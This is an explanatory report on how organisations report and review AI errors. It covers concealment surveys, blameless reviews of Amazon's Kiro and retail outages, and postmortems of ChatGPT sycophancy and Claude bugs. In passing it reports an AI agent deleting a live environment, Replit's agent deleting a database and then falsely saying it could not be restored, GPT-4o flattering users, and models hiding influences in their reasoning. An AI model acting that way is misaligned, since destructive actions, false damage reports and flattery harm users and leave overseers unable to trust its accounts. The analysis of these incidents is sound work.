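People often conceal their use of AI. Lockey and Gillespie report that in the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 61% of employees had avoided revealing their AI use and 55% had passed off AI-generated material as their own. As noted earlier, 66% had relied on AI output without evaluating it. If the 61% and the 66% are shares of the same group, at least 27% had both avoided revealing their AI use and relied on unevaluated output at some point, though not necessarily for the same piece of work.

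Hiding the use of AI makes an error harder to report. Somebody who has presented an AI summary as their own work can't explain the mistake in it without also admitting that they used AI. People have ordinary reasons to hide their AI use. Lockey and Gillespie point to research in which people trusted colleagues less for being open about using AI. They also found that fewer than half of employees had received any training or policy guidance on AI, so many people may not know whether their use is allowed. Their survey can't show how much of the concealment comes from fear of blame rather than embarrassment or the belief that it's nobody's business.

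Business leaders also disagree about who is responsible for an AI system's errors. In 2026, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School asked more than 1,000 managers and other business leaders who is responsible when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks itself, such as sending emails) makes a serious mistake. According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter named the employee using the agent, about a quarter named that employee's manager, and about a quarter named the company's risk team. Around 10% blamed the vendor, and about as many were unsure.

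One incident in the Entrepreneur article suggests why they disagree. An employee at a large US retailer used AI to automate emails to customers, and a mistake in the instructions led it to send false refund and cancellation notices to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. The story comes from an executive at a company that sells employee-monitoring software, so it is not neutral. The employee wrote the instructions, a manager presumably allowed the project, and somebody let the tool email thousands of customers without a limit or a trial run. Any of them could have prevented the false notices. If nobody has decided in advance who is responsible for what, employees have to guess, and cautious ones will assume they will be held responsible.

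In an IBM survey of 8,800 employees and 1,500 heads of human resources, 43% of the employees said they take the blame when AI goes wrong, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *‘It was the AI, not me’* (2026). Where the head of human resources shared responsibility for deciding which decisions stay with people, 76% of employees felt safe questioning or overriding AI recommendations, compared with 43% where human resources only advised. Companies that involve human resources in such decisions probably differ in many other ways, which may explain some of the gap. Feeling safe to question a recommendation is also different from reporting one's own mistake.

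*Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) describes one of the few experiments on blame for AI errors. TRADESAFE, a company that sells workplace safety equipment, asked 514 US workers in industries such as manufacturing and construction about a safety procedure that contained a mistake. TRADESAFE randomly told each respondent that a person had written it, that AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, or that AI had drafted it and no one had reviewed it. When the unreviewed AI draft caused a serious injury, 56% blamed company leadership or the safety department and 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document. Fewer respondents blamed either of those two when a person had written the procedure (49%) or when someone had reviewed the AI's draft (39%).

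If the three groups were about equal in size, the gap between 56% and 49% could be due to chance, but the gap between 56% and 39% probably isn't. So these workers thought much of the fault lay in failing to arrange a review. The IBM employees were describing what happens to them, which may have little to do with what their colleagues consider fair. TRADESAFE also found that managers' knowledge was patchy. In its survey, 74% of company leaders said that someone independently reviewed AI-drafted safety documents at their workplace, compared with 36% of frontline workers and 23% of safety professionals. Only 18% of all respondents knew of a formal policy on who was accountable for errors in these documents.

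Very few studies have measured how the reporting of AI errors varies with blame or *psychological safety*, the belief that one can admit a mistake without humiliation or punishment. The surveys above are correlational or ask about attitudes, and the TRADESAFE experiment measured whom people blame, not whether they would report errors. Nobody has yet repeated Edmondson's study of drug errors with AI errors, which would require counting the errors that teams report and having independent reviewers search the same work for unreported ones. Blame probably suppresses reports of AI errors too, since the consequences of admitting them are much the same, but how strongly it does so is unknown.

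### Whether protection makes people careless

If employees can escape punishment by reporting a mistake, they may put less effort into avoiding mistakes. This is a serious worry with AI because checking its output is often the only slow part of the job left. A person who skips the check saves time every day, while errors surface only occasionally. Courts use the same reasoning when they fine lawyers for invented citations.

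Punishment is a weak deterrent when most errors go unnoticed, and it also discourages reporting. Suppose an unreported error has a 10% chance of being discovered, and the employer issues the same warning however it learns of the error. An employee who finds her own error is certain to get a warning if she reports it but has only a 10% chance of getting one if she doesn't, so the penalty falls mostly on honest people. To make reporting the safer choice, the employer has to treat reported errors much more lightly than concealed ones, as a just culture does.

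People in a just culture can still be disciplined for what they report. In most versions, managers support a person who made an honest slip, coach one who took a shortcut without appreciating the risk, and discipline one who knowingly took an unjustifiable risk. They often apply a substitution test, asking whether a comparably trained colleague in the same position would probably have done the same. If so, disciplining this person won't make the next one less likely to repeat the error.

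The hard cases combine a deliberate shortcut with an accidental error. Suppose the delivery company requires its finance manager to trace every figure in a board paper to its source. The paper is due at five o'clock, the operations review is in a folder she can't open, and the analyst has gone home. She knows the rule but sends the paper without tracing the 18%. Two days later she gets the review, finds the mistake and tells the finance director.

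Employment lawyer Vanessa Lapointe told Canadian HR Reporter that discipline is appropriate when trained employees ignore a policy and fail to verify AI output, but that employers should investigate first and avoid automatic penalties. The ASRS waiver might not help the finance manager, because it covers only inadvertent violations and she chose to skip the check. Under a just culture, whether to discipline her would depend on what the company's investigation finds.

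| What the company finds | A reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Other managers skip the check when a paper is late, and the directors know it | Give finance access to the files or move the deadline, with no formal penalty for her alone |
| Other managers delay the paper or mark the figure as unchecked | Coach her to do the same, and warn her formally if she has skipped the check before |
| She signed a form saying that she had traced the figures | Discipline her for the false statement, with some credit for reporting the error |
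| She found the error and kept quiet until a director asked | Discipline her for concealment |

In the first two situations, her prompt report should count heavily in her favour because it gave the board a chance to reconsider before anyone signed a contract. The response should be the same even if the 18% happened to be right, because she took the same risk, although most companies would then never notice the missing check.

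A better way to discourage carelessness may be to penalize people for skipping the check instead of for reporting an error. For instance, a few spot checks of board papers each month would show whether people had traced their figures. People would then have a reason to check even if nobody admitted to errors, and those who found an error afterwards would lose little by reporting it. Spot checks take someone's time, though, and the approach works only if deadlines leave people enough time to check their work.

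### Reporting channels in healthcare and law

American hospitals have the nearest equivalent to aviation's system. In guidance on the responsible use of AI published in September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits many of these hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) encourage hospitals to report AI safety events voluntarily and without identifying details. Hospitals can do this, for instance, through patient safety organisations, independent bodies that collect reports from many providers and look for patterns. A hospital that receives a faulty AI tool could then learn from another hospital's near miss, an opportunity the TWA crew did not have in 1974.

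The guidance is voluntary and creates no legal rights for staff, but an older federal law, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, does. It bars a healthcare provider from punishing an employee for reporting information in good faith so that it can go to a patient safety organisation. A nurse who reports that an AI draft overlooked signs of a blood clot could have some protection, even if nobody came to harm. However, the law does not excuse a careless check that her employer learns about in another way.

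The European Union's AI Act makes organisations responsible for reporting. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems, such as tools for selecting job applicants, to monitor those systems and inform the provider and the authorities of any serious incident. Article 73 requires the provider to report such incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them and sooner in the most serious cases. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

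These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect before those dates. Separate EU rules protect whistleblowers who report breaches of the Act, but a wrong percentage in a summary doesn't normally breach it.

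California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids companies that develop the most powerful AI models from retaliating against employees responsible for managing safety risks who report a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. The largest developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

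None of these AI rules protects an ordinary office worker who reports a routine error. The analyst in the 18% example doesn't work in a hospital or for an AI developer, a summarising tool isn't usually a high-risk system, and a £350,000 overestimate isn't a catastrophe. Unless general employment law helps her, she depends on her employer for protection. It would therefore be sensible for employers to put in writing who receives such reports, how quickly people must make them and how the company will treat people who report errors.

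## Amazon's outages and the practice of blameless review

After somebody reports an error, the organisation has to find out how it happened without discouraging people from reporting others. Many software companies use a blameless review for this, and Amazon has run its own version for more than two decades. AI tools contributed to two incidents at Amazon, in December 2025 and March 2026, and both times the company said publicly that a person had made the mistake.

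### Origins in aviation and medicine

In the Second World War, American bomber pilots who had just landed sometimes raised the wheels when they meant to raise the flaps, and the aircraft dropped onto the runway. The official explanation was pilot error. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two controls sat side by side and felt the same, and he proposed giving them different shapes. Telling pilots to concentrate would have left the identical controls in place. Airliners still have a wheel-shaped knob for the wheels and a wing-shaped one for the flaps.

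Aviation regulators later wrote this approach into their rules. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, investigators examine accidents only to prevent more of them, not to assign blame or liability. Doctors have long discussed deaths and complications at morbidity and mortality conferences, though these could be hard on the surgeon who had operated. In the late 1990s the US Department of Veterans Affairs chose James Bagian, a doctor and former astronaut, to lead its new patient safety centre, which taught hospitals to look for causes in equipment and procedures.

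John Allspaw, then an executive at the online marketplace Etsy, introduced many software engineers to blameless review in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012). At Etsy, engineers who had contributed to an outage described what they had done, seen and assumed, without fear of punishment. Allspaw argued that they were still accountable. They knew more than anyone about how the error had happened, so he expected them to help prevent the next one.

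Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2016) made blameless review close to standard. It advises teams to decide in advance which incidents need a review, such as any loss of data and any failure that the monitoring system missed and a person had to discover. The second example matters for unnoticed errors because it requires teams to review errors found by luck, even if they did little harm.

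### What goes into a review

Reviewers start by building a timeline from logs, messages and people's recollections. It should record what each person knew at each moment, because once everybody knows that a command took down a website, people easily assume that whoever typed it should have expected that.

The impact section covers who was affected, for how long and at what cost. If the error was in a document, the section should also list the decisions people based on that document, such as the board's approval of the routing software.

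The review then lists the contributing conditions, and there are nearly always several. A reviewer can test each one by asking whether the incident would still have happened, or been as bad, without it. The section on detection covers who or what noticed the fault, how long that took and what could have revealed it sooner.

Finally, the reviewers list actions, each with an owner and a date. Each action should be specific enough that someone can later tell whether it was done, which rules out actions like "Be more careful with AI output".

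Amazon calls its version of blameless review Correction of Error, or COE. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the division that rents out computing power, publishes guidance for customers who want to use the process. A COE document covers the impact, the timeline, supporting data, how the team detected and fixed the problem, the lessons, and corrective actions with owners and dates. To find the cause, the team asks "why?" repeatedly, a method known as the five whys. AWS warns teams not to use the process to assign blame. During a major outage, a separate team of experienced engineers handles the response, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage*.

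Amazon wrote in a statement on the December incident that its teams review COEs together, whether or not an incident affected customers. This is a good rule because harmless and serious failures often have the same causes. However, outsiders rarely see the results. The Stack, a technology news site, counted roughly one full public postmortem a year on AWS's incident page.

### The December interruption

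In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an AWS system had gone down for 13 hours in mid-December. Four sources told the paper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers and settings in which a program runs.

People at Amazon also told the newspaper that this was the second recent disruption involving AI tools. A senior employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

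Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action unless users configure it otherwise, but the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

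Amazon added several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Stack pointed out that Amazon hadn't specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule applies when an agent gets access.

Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. So Amazon and the newspaper agree that a second event happened, but disagree about which division it affected.

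### The March outages

Amazon's shopping website then had four serious incidents in one week, according to the Financial Times. In the worst, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *‘Proceed with caution’* that more than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector. Amazon at the time blamed "a software code deployment".

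Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the retail site's technology, devoted part of a weekly meeting on 10 March to the outages. A briefing note for the meeting, which the Financial Times obtained, described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each fault had spread widely. The note linked the incidents to "Gen-AI assisted changes" among other factors. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, it also cited new uses of generative AI "for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

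The newspaper saw two versions of the document. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that someone removed the reference to generative AI before the meeting. The document's author may have corrected an unsupported claim, or someone may have cut an embarrassing finding. A note of who made the change and why would have shown which explanation was right.

Amazon responded on 11 March that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Amazon did not say which outage this was, so it may not have been the six-hour one. Amazon also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims, but didn't specify which.

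The Financial Times reported that, after the outages, junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing any such requirement, but the claim continued to circulate. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary for business leaders, presents the extra reviews as fact.

Amazon does seem to have tightened its controls on software changes. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes internal documents about temporary rules for roughly 335 critical retail systems, meant to add "controlled friction" to software changes. If those rules applied to every change, whether written by a person or by AI, Amazon could still truthfully deny having a new approval rule for AI.

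### "User error" as a conclusion

Amazon's explanation of the December interruption may well be accurate. Kiro could have deleted the environment because the engineer's role was too broad, and nothing in the Financial Times's account rules this out. In its statement, Amazon does not dispute that Kiro deleted the environment. The disagreement is mostly about which of these facts to call the cause.

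Under the five whys, Cost Explorer failed because Kiro deleted its environment, and Kiro could do that because the role it was using allowed it. The next question is why the role was broader than anyone expected, which Amazon hasn't answered publicly. A reviewer would also want to know why Kiro deleted the environment instead of making a smaller repair, and why nobody stopped it. Allspaw criticised the five whys in *The Infinite Hows* (2014) because the method tends to lead people down a single path to a single cause.

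The right fix depends on why nobody stopped the deletion. If Kiro asks for authorisation by default, then either somebody had changed the setting or somebody approved the deletion. If somebody had changed the setting, Amazon might prevent people from switching off authorisation requests on live systems. If an engineer approved the deletion, perhaps after approving dozens of harmless requests, Amazon would need to make destructive requests look different from routine ones. Peer review of production access could help in both cases, but a peer who approves access won't necessarily see what the agent later proposes to do.

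Amazon argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. Any tool or person with the same permissions could have deleted a live environment, but that doesn't mean a person would have been as likely to do so. An experienced engineer might have hesitated, though engineers have also deleted live systems without using AI.

A company could settle this by comparing how often changes with and without AI tools cause incidents. In February an Amazon spokesperson said the company had not seen compelling evidence that incidents involving misconfigured access controls were more common with AI tools, according to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, which quotes The Register.

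Evidence about the safety of AI tools depends on how reviewers classify incidents. Suppose AI tools are involved in 20% of a company's changes in a year and in 15 of its 60 incidents, or 25%. That difference would be a reason to look closer. If reviewers file 12 of the 15 under "user error", the AI share of incidents falls to 5% and the tools appear unusually safe.

Amazon's statement about March has the same weakness. Amazon wrote that the cause of the one AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI", but also that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice from an AI tool. Following that advice was an error of commission, and the inaccurate advice was one of the conditions that led to it. In Amazon's defence, the tool drew on a wiki that was already out of date, so an engineer who had gone straight to the wiki might have made the same mistake. Amazon also acknowledged that its systems had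 let the error spread further than it should have, the sort of finding a blameless review should produce.

Blaming the AI would not help either. If Amazon had concluded that Kiro caused the December interruption and withdrawn it, the overly broad role would still have been available to the next agent, script or tired engineer. West Midlands Police's suspension of Copilot likewise removed the tool without fixing the conditions that let the error through.

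Given the research on blame in the previous section, the public wording may also affect what employees report. Engineers read the news, so the next one who follows bad AI advice will know how Amazon described the last one. In *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, Quinn (2026), a consultant and longtime critic of AWS, accuses Amazon of sacrificing its engineers' reputations to protect its AI products. He also says that AWS handles ordinary outages very well but becomes defensive when somebody mentions AI. His column is polemical, and a press statement isn't a COE, so Amazon's internal reviews may have covered everything discussed here.

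### A worked review of the outdated-wiki incident

Amazon has not published its review of this incident. The middle column below contains the company's public statements, and everything in the right-hand column is invented to show what a complete review might look like.

| Part of the review | Known from Amazon's statement | Assumed for this example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline | An engineer followed inaccurate advice from an AI tool, which had drawn it from an outdated wiki | The wiki page had been wrong since June 2025. At 09:10 the engineer asked how to change a checkout setting, and at 09:25 she applied the answer. Orders began failing at 09:31, and she reversed the change at 10:41 |
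| Impact | The error had a broader effect than Amazon's systems should have allowed | Some customers could not pay for 70 minutes |
| Contributing conditions | The wiki was out of date, the advice was wrong and the systems did not contain the error | Nobody owned the page, the tool did not show the page's date, and the change reached every server at once |
| Detection | Nothing | An alarm went off at 09:43, but the team did not connect it to the change until 10:30 |
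| Actions | Amazon "addressed the issue" and updated internal guidance | See the next table |

On these assumptions, the engineer's change took 65 minutes to detect. The wiki page had been wrong for about nine months, and other people may have received the same advice in that time. Some may have acted on it without causing an outage, in which case their errors are still in place. The first action below is therefore a search for any such errors.

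| Assumed action | Owner | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Search the AI tool's logs for others who received this advice, and check their changes | Operations lead | 13 March |
| Apply checkout changes to 1% of servers first and wait 15 minutes | Checkout team | 27 March |
| Show the source page and its last edit date beside every answer | AI tools team | 10 April |
| Give every wiki page an owner and an expiry date, and stop the tool from reading expired pages | Documentation team | 30 April |

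The second action is probably the most valuable, because it limits the damage from any bad change, whether the cause is an old wiki, a typing mistake or something an AI tool made up. With a 15-minute wait, the team would have had nine minutes to notice orders failing on 1% of servers. They would also need a more sensitive alarm, because the one in this example took 12 minutes to go off when every server was affected. Expiry dates would only deal with advice that is wrong because it is old.

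None of the actions requires engineers to verify AI advice. Such a rule is useful only if engineers have a reliable source to check the advice against. In this case, the engineer would naturally have checked the wiki, found the same wrong instruction and felt reassured.

The review identifies the engineer by role, not by name. Her account would still be essential, because only she can explain why the answer looked right and whether she had any doubts.

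### When an AI agent took part

The engineer who followed the wiki advice can explain what she was thinking, but Kiro can't reliably do the same. A reviewer can type "why did you delete the environment?" and get a fluent answer, but a language model usually has no memory of an earlier session beyond the text that the software has saved. It writes a new answer to fit the question and the transcript, and that answer may well build on any wrong assumption in the question.

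A model's explanation of its answer can be false even when the model writes it while producing the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints to test questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may disclose such influences more often, but a reviewer would need evidence of that before relying on their reasoning. The written reasoning is still worth reading for leads to check against other records.

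False statements about the damage can also slow the repair. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, and then told him he couldn't restore it. He tried anyway, and the restore worked.

People also misremember and rationalise, so the difference is partly one of degree. But a person can supply facts that no log contains, such as that a colleague had told her the system was only a test copy. With an agent, the records are nearly all the evidence. Reviewers need the exact prompt and any standing instructions, the model version and settings, the documents the agent read, every command it ran and when, its permissions, and each approval request and the reply. For the December interruption, the approval records alone would show whether anyone had agreed to the deletion.

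Much of this evidence disappears quickly unless somebody saves it. In the wiki incident, the team should save a copy of the page before correcting it, because the correction can destroy the text the tool relied on. Suppliers also update their models, sometimes without the customer noticing, and many companies delete logs after a few weeks. An agent's logs can contain passwords or customer data, so the company has to restrict who can read them.

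Engineers normally confirm the cause of a fault by reproducing it, which is harder with a language model. Most tools choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. Turning off the randomness doesn't fully solve this, because the way a server groups requests slightly alters the arithmetic. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with the randomness setting at zero and got 80 different answers.

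A single clean rerun therefore proves very little. If an agent chooses a destructive action in a fraction p of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n reruns is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a fault that occurs 5% of the time, one rerun has a 5% chance of showing it and 20 reruns have a 64% chance. The team would need 59 for a 95% chance. Each rerun would also need an isolated copy of the system with the original model, permissions and documents, but the supplier may have withdrawn the model.

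Reruns have one advantage over interviews, because the team can run the substitution test (would a comparable colleague have done the same?) on an agent, while with people it must rely on judgement. If the AI tool gives the wrong advice in 37 of 40 reruns with the old wiki page and in one of 40 without it, the page contributed heavily to the error, and removing it would prevent most repeats. The team could also try a different model, or an instruction to check the age of every source, and choose a repair based on the results.

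The agent doesn't need protection from blame, because it won't hide anything for fear of losing its job. The people who wrote the prompt, set the permissions or approved the plan might hide things for that reason, and the agent is convenient to blame because it can't contradict their account. Reviewers should record these people's decisions as carefully as the agent's commands.

### Objections and evidence

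Some people think blamelessness lets everyone escape responsibility, because if conditions are always the cause, nobody has to answer for granting the broad role or ignoring the wiki. A good review partly addresses this by giving every follow-up action an owner, who has to answer if the deadline passes and nothing has changed. The company can also discipline recklessness or concealment in a separate process run by different people, so that engineers don't treat the review as a trial.

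The objection applies more strongly to senior managers, because they decide what a review covers. Quinn argues that Amazon pushed engineers to use AI tools while laying off the people who would have to supervise the results. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Roytburg. No public evidence shows that the cuts or the pressure to use AI contributed to either incident, but a reviewer should be free to ask whether they did. An engineer may not feel free to question her own vice president's policy, so it helps if the reviewer reports to someone outside the vice president's division.

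Amazon has since changed at least its official expectations. In October 2026 it revised its guideline for software engineers to stress that the outcome matters more than which tools they use, according to *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, by Terkowitz (2026), one of its senior engineers. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the revised guideline puts results for customers ahead of how much AI engineers use. Whatever prompted the revision, it gives engineers less reason to use an AI tool on tasks where it doesn't help.

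Another complaint is that reviews produce documents nobody reads. Google's engineers warn in their book that "An unreviewed postmortem might as well never have existed". They recommend having senior engineers review drafts and holding reading groups for past incidents. Amazon's weekly operations meetings serve a similar purpose. A company can check whether these practices work by tracking how many actions its teams complete on time and how often a new incident involves a condition that an earlier review identified.

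By that second measure, hospitals have had disappointing results. Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, examined 302 reviews from eight years at one American academic medical centre. Several types of event kept happening despite repeated reviews. The most common of the 731 proposed solutions were training (20%), process changes (about 20%) and reinforcing an existing policy (15%). Training and policy reminders depend on people remembering them, so they are usually weaker than a physical or technical change such as Chapanis's control knobs. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many events the reviews prevented.

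There is better evidence that discussing performance helps in general. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013), in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, combined the results of 46 samples and found that people and teams who held debriefs performed about 25% better than those who didn't. But many of these debriefs followed training exercises, and performing better isn't the same as avoiding a repeat of a particular failure. There appears to be no controlled study showing that blameless reviews reduce repeat incidents in software, let alone incidents involving AI. The case for them rests mostly on the evidence about reporting, the results of debriefs and examples like the bomber controls. A company whose reviews lead only to reminders and training will probably get results like the hospital's.

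Blameless review protects individuals who speak openly, not the companies that sell AI tools. A hospital can decline to punish a nurse for misreading a drug pump and still demand that the manufacturer change the display, or sue it. Similarly, a customer can list the AI agent's behaviour as a contributing condition, send the logs to the supplier and ask for a fix by a certain date. A review that concludes only that the customer's own permissions were too broad could shield the supplier, which would then have no reason to change a product that deletes live systems. The contract determines whether the supplier has to respond to a request for a fix, so a buyer should negotiate access to logs and notice of model changes before anything goes wrong.

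Amazon was in a more awkward position in December because it both used Kiro and sold it to other companies. "User error" was the explanation that did the least harm to the product. The Post Office had a similar interest in blaming sub-postmasters when it defended Horizon, with far worse consequences. Amazon's explanation could still be correct, but its commercial interest is a reason for someone outside the company to check it. Kiro's other customers would benefit most from the details, since they may have given it equally broad permissions. Amazon could publish a timeline and the approval records without naming the engineer. Some AI developers have published detailed postmortems of faults in their own systems.

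## AI developers that found faults in their own systems late

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, are better placed than most of their customers to find faults in AI systems, because they keep the logs and employ people to test each new version. But both have published accounts of faults they discovered days, weeks or months late. Some faults made a model's answers worse. In others, which became known in the summer of 2026, AI agents that the companies were testing broke into other organisations' computers.

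### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing.

OpenAI ran the new version on fixed sets of questions, gave it to a small number of users to see how they liked it (an A/B test), and had experienced staff talk to it. The first two checks went well. Some of the staff said the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its pre-release tests measured it.

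The company therefore had to decide whether to hold back a popular update because of a vague misgiving. It released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because people often like being agreed with, which made the fault look like an improvement. The same preference probably contributed to the fault, since OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this helped make the model sycophantic. The fixed questions didn't cover sycophancy, so the only remaining check was the judgment of staff who had talked to the model.

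Testers probably have small doubts about most updates, and a company that held back every update that raised one would release very little. But OpenAI could have asked the uneasy testers for examples and turned those into a quick test, such as describing a hundred bad plans to the old and new versions and counting how often each version praised them.

OpenAI watched the early reactions and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI took only about three days to detect the fault, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the fault. In that statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It published its account of the testers' doubts on 2 May.

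OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, announce even subtle updates and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. The first promise matters most, because a test for sycophancy won't catch a different fault that nobody has thought to measure.

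### Three bugs in Claude

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic began investigating in late August and found three separate bugs in the systems that run the model. It describes them in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

The first bug appeared on 5 August. Anthropic had set up some servers for a coming version of its Sonnet 4 model that could handle much longer documents, and some ordinary requests went to those servers by mistake. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the error more common, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

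The second bug, a wrong setting introduced on 25 August, occasionally caused Claude to produce words that made no sense in context. Someone who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer.

The third bug was harder to find. A language model writes by calculating how likely each possible next word is and then picking from the most likely ones. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its system sometimes dropped the most likely word, and its engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug, in software that prepares Claude's code to run on Google's chips, and this bug could now make the system drop the most likely word. It appeared and disappeared with unrelated changes, such as whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools.

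Anthropic deployed a fix for the first bug after 30 days and reversed the second after eight. It removed the third from one model on 4 September and from another on 12 September, after noticing complaints about the latter that were consistent with the bug. On the same day, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page on its public status site, reported that the company had identified the causes.

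### Why the tests and complaints didn't settle it

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still reach the right answer. The company also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary by chance. For example, if a model normally gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right, chance alone typically moves its score by about 1.3 percentage points. A bug that ruined 0.8% of the answers would lower the score by about 0.6 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

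At 16%, the same bug could lower the score by up to 13 points. That drop would be obvious only to someone testing the live service at the time. Anthropic has since said it will continuously run quality evaluations on the systems customers use.

The complaints were correct, but Anthropic says that it couldn't at first distinguish them from the normal variation in user feedback. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too, so some users had repeated problems while others saw nothing wrong. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's change to the servers.

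In the postmortem, Anthropic also denies that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. Users who suspected this had the wrong explanation for a real decline. Someone reading such a complaint may dismiss it because the explanation is wrong, even though users can reliably report what the answers looked like, if not what caused the decline.

Sorting complaints by model would help developers notice faults sooner. Suppose a company gets 400 complaints a day, give or take 40. If a new bug adds 30, the total still looks normal. But if those 30 all concern one model that usually gets 50, give or take 10, the rise to 80 is easy to see. Listing recent changes beside each model's count would give engineers somewhere to start looking for the cause.

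### A repeat in Claude Code

In April 2026 Anthropic published a similar account about its programming tool, Claude Code. The company reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that three changes had made the tool worse at different times in March and April.

| Change | Effect | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude spends less effort on each answer by default | Faster but weaker answers | 4 March | 7 April |
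| A bug repeatedly deletes Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | Forgetful and repetitive work | 26 March | 10 April |
| A new instruction limits the length of Claude's messages | Worse code | 16 April | 20 April |

The first was a deliberate trade-off that Anthropic had announced inside the product, and its mistake was misjudging what customers would prefer. The other two were unnoticed errors. The second got past several human and automated code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. Staff often used a different version of Claude Code from the one customers had, and Anthropic now wants more staff to use the public version.

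Several weeks of internal testing had shown no sign of harm from the length limit. Anthropic found the problem only after complaints led it to remove instructions one at a time and run a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic again reported that the first complaints were hard to tell from normal variation. The 2025 bugs were in the systems that run the model. This time those systems worked properly and the faults were in the product built around them, so the promises Anthropic made in September had not necessarily failed. But a company that improves its checks only where the last fault occurred will keep depending on customers to find the next one. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic rejected suggestions that it hadn't been transparent and pointed to the postmortem.

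As part of the investigation, Anthropic also tested AI code review by giving the faulty change to two of its models. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and the older Opus 4.6 did not. A single bug can't establish either model's detection rate, but a company that saves its past bugs this way will gradually build a set of known errors to test reviewers on.

### AI agents that broke into other organisations

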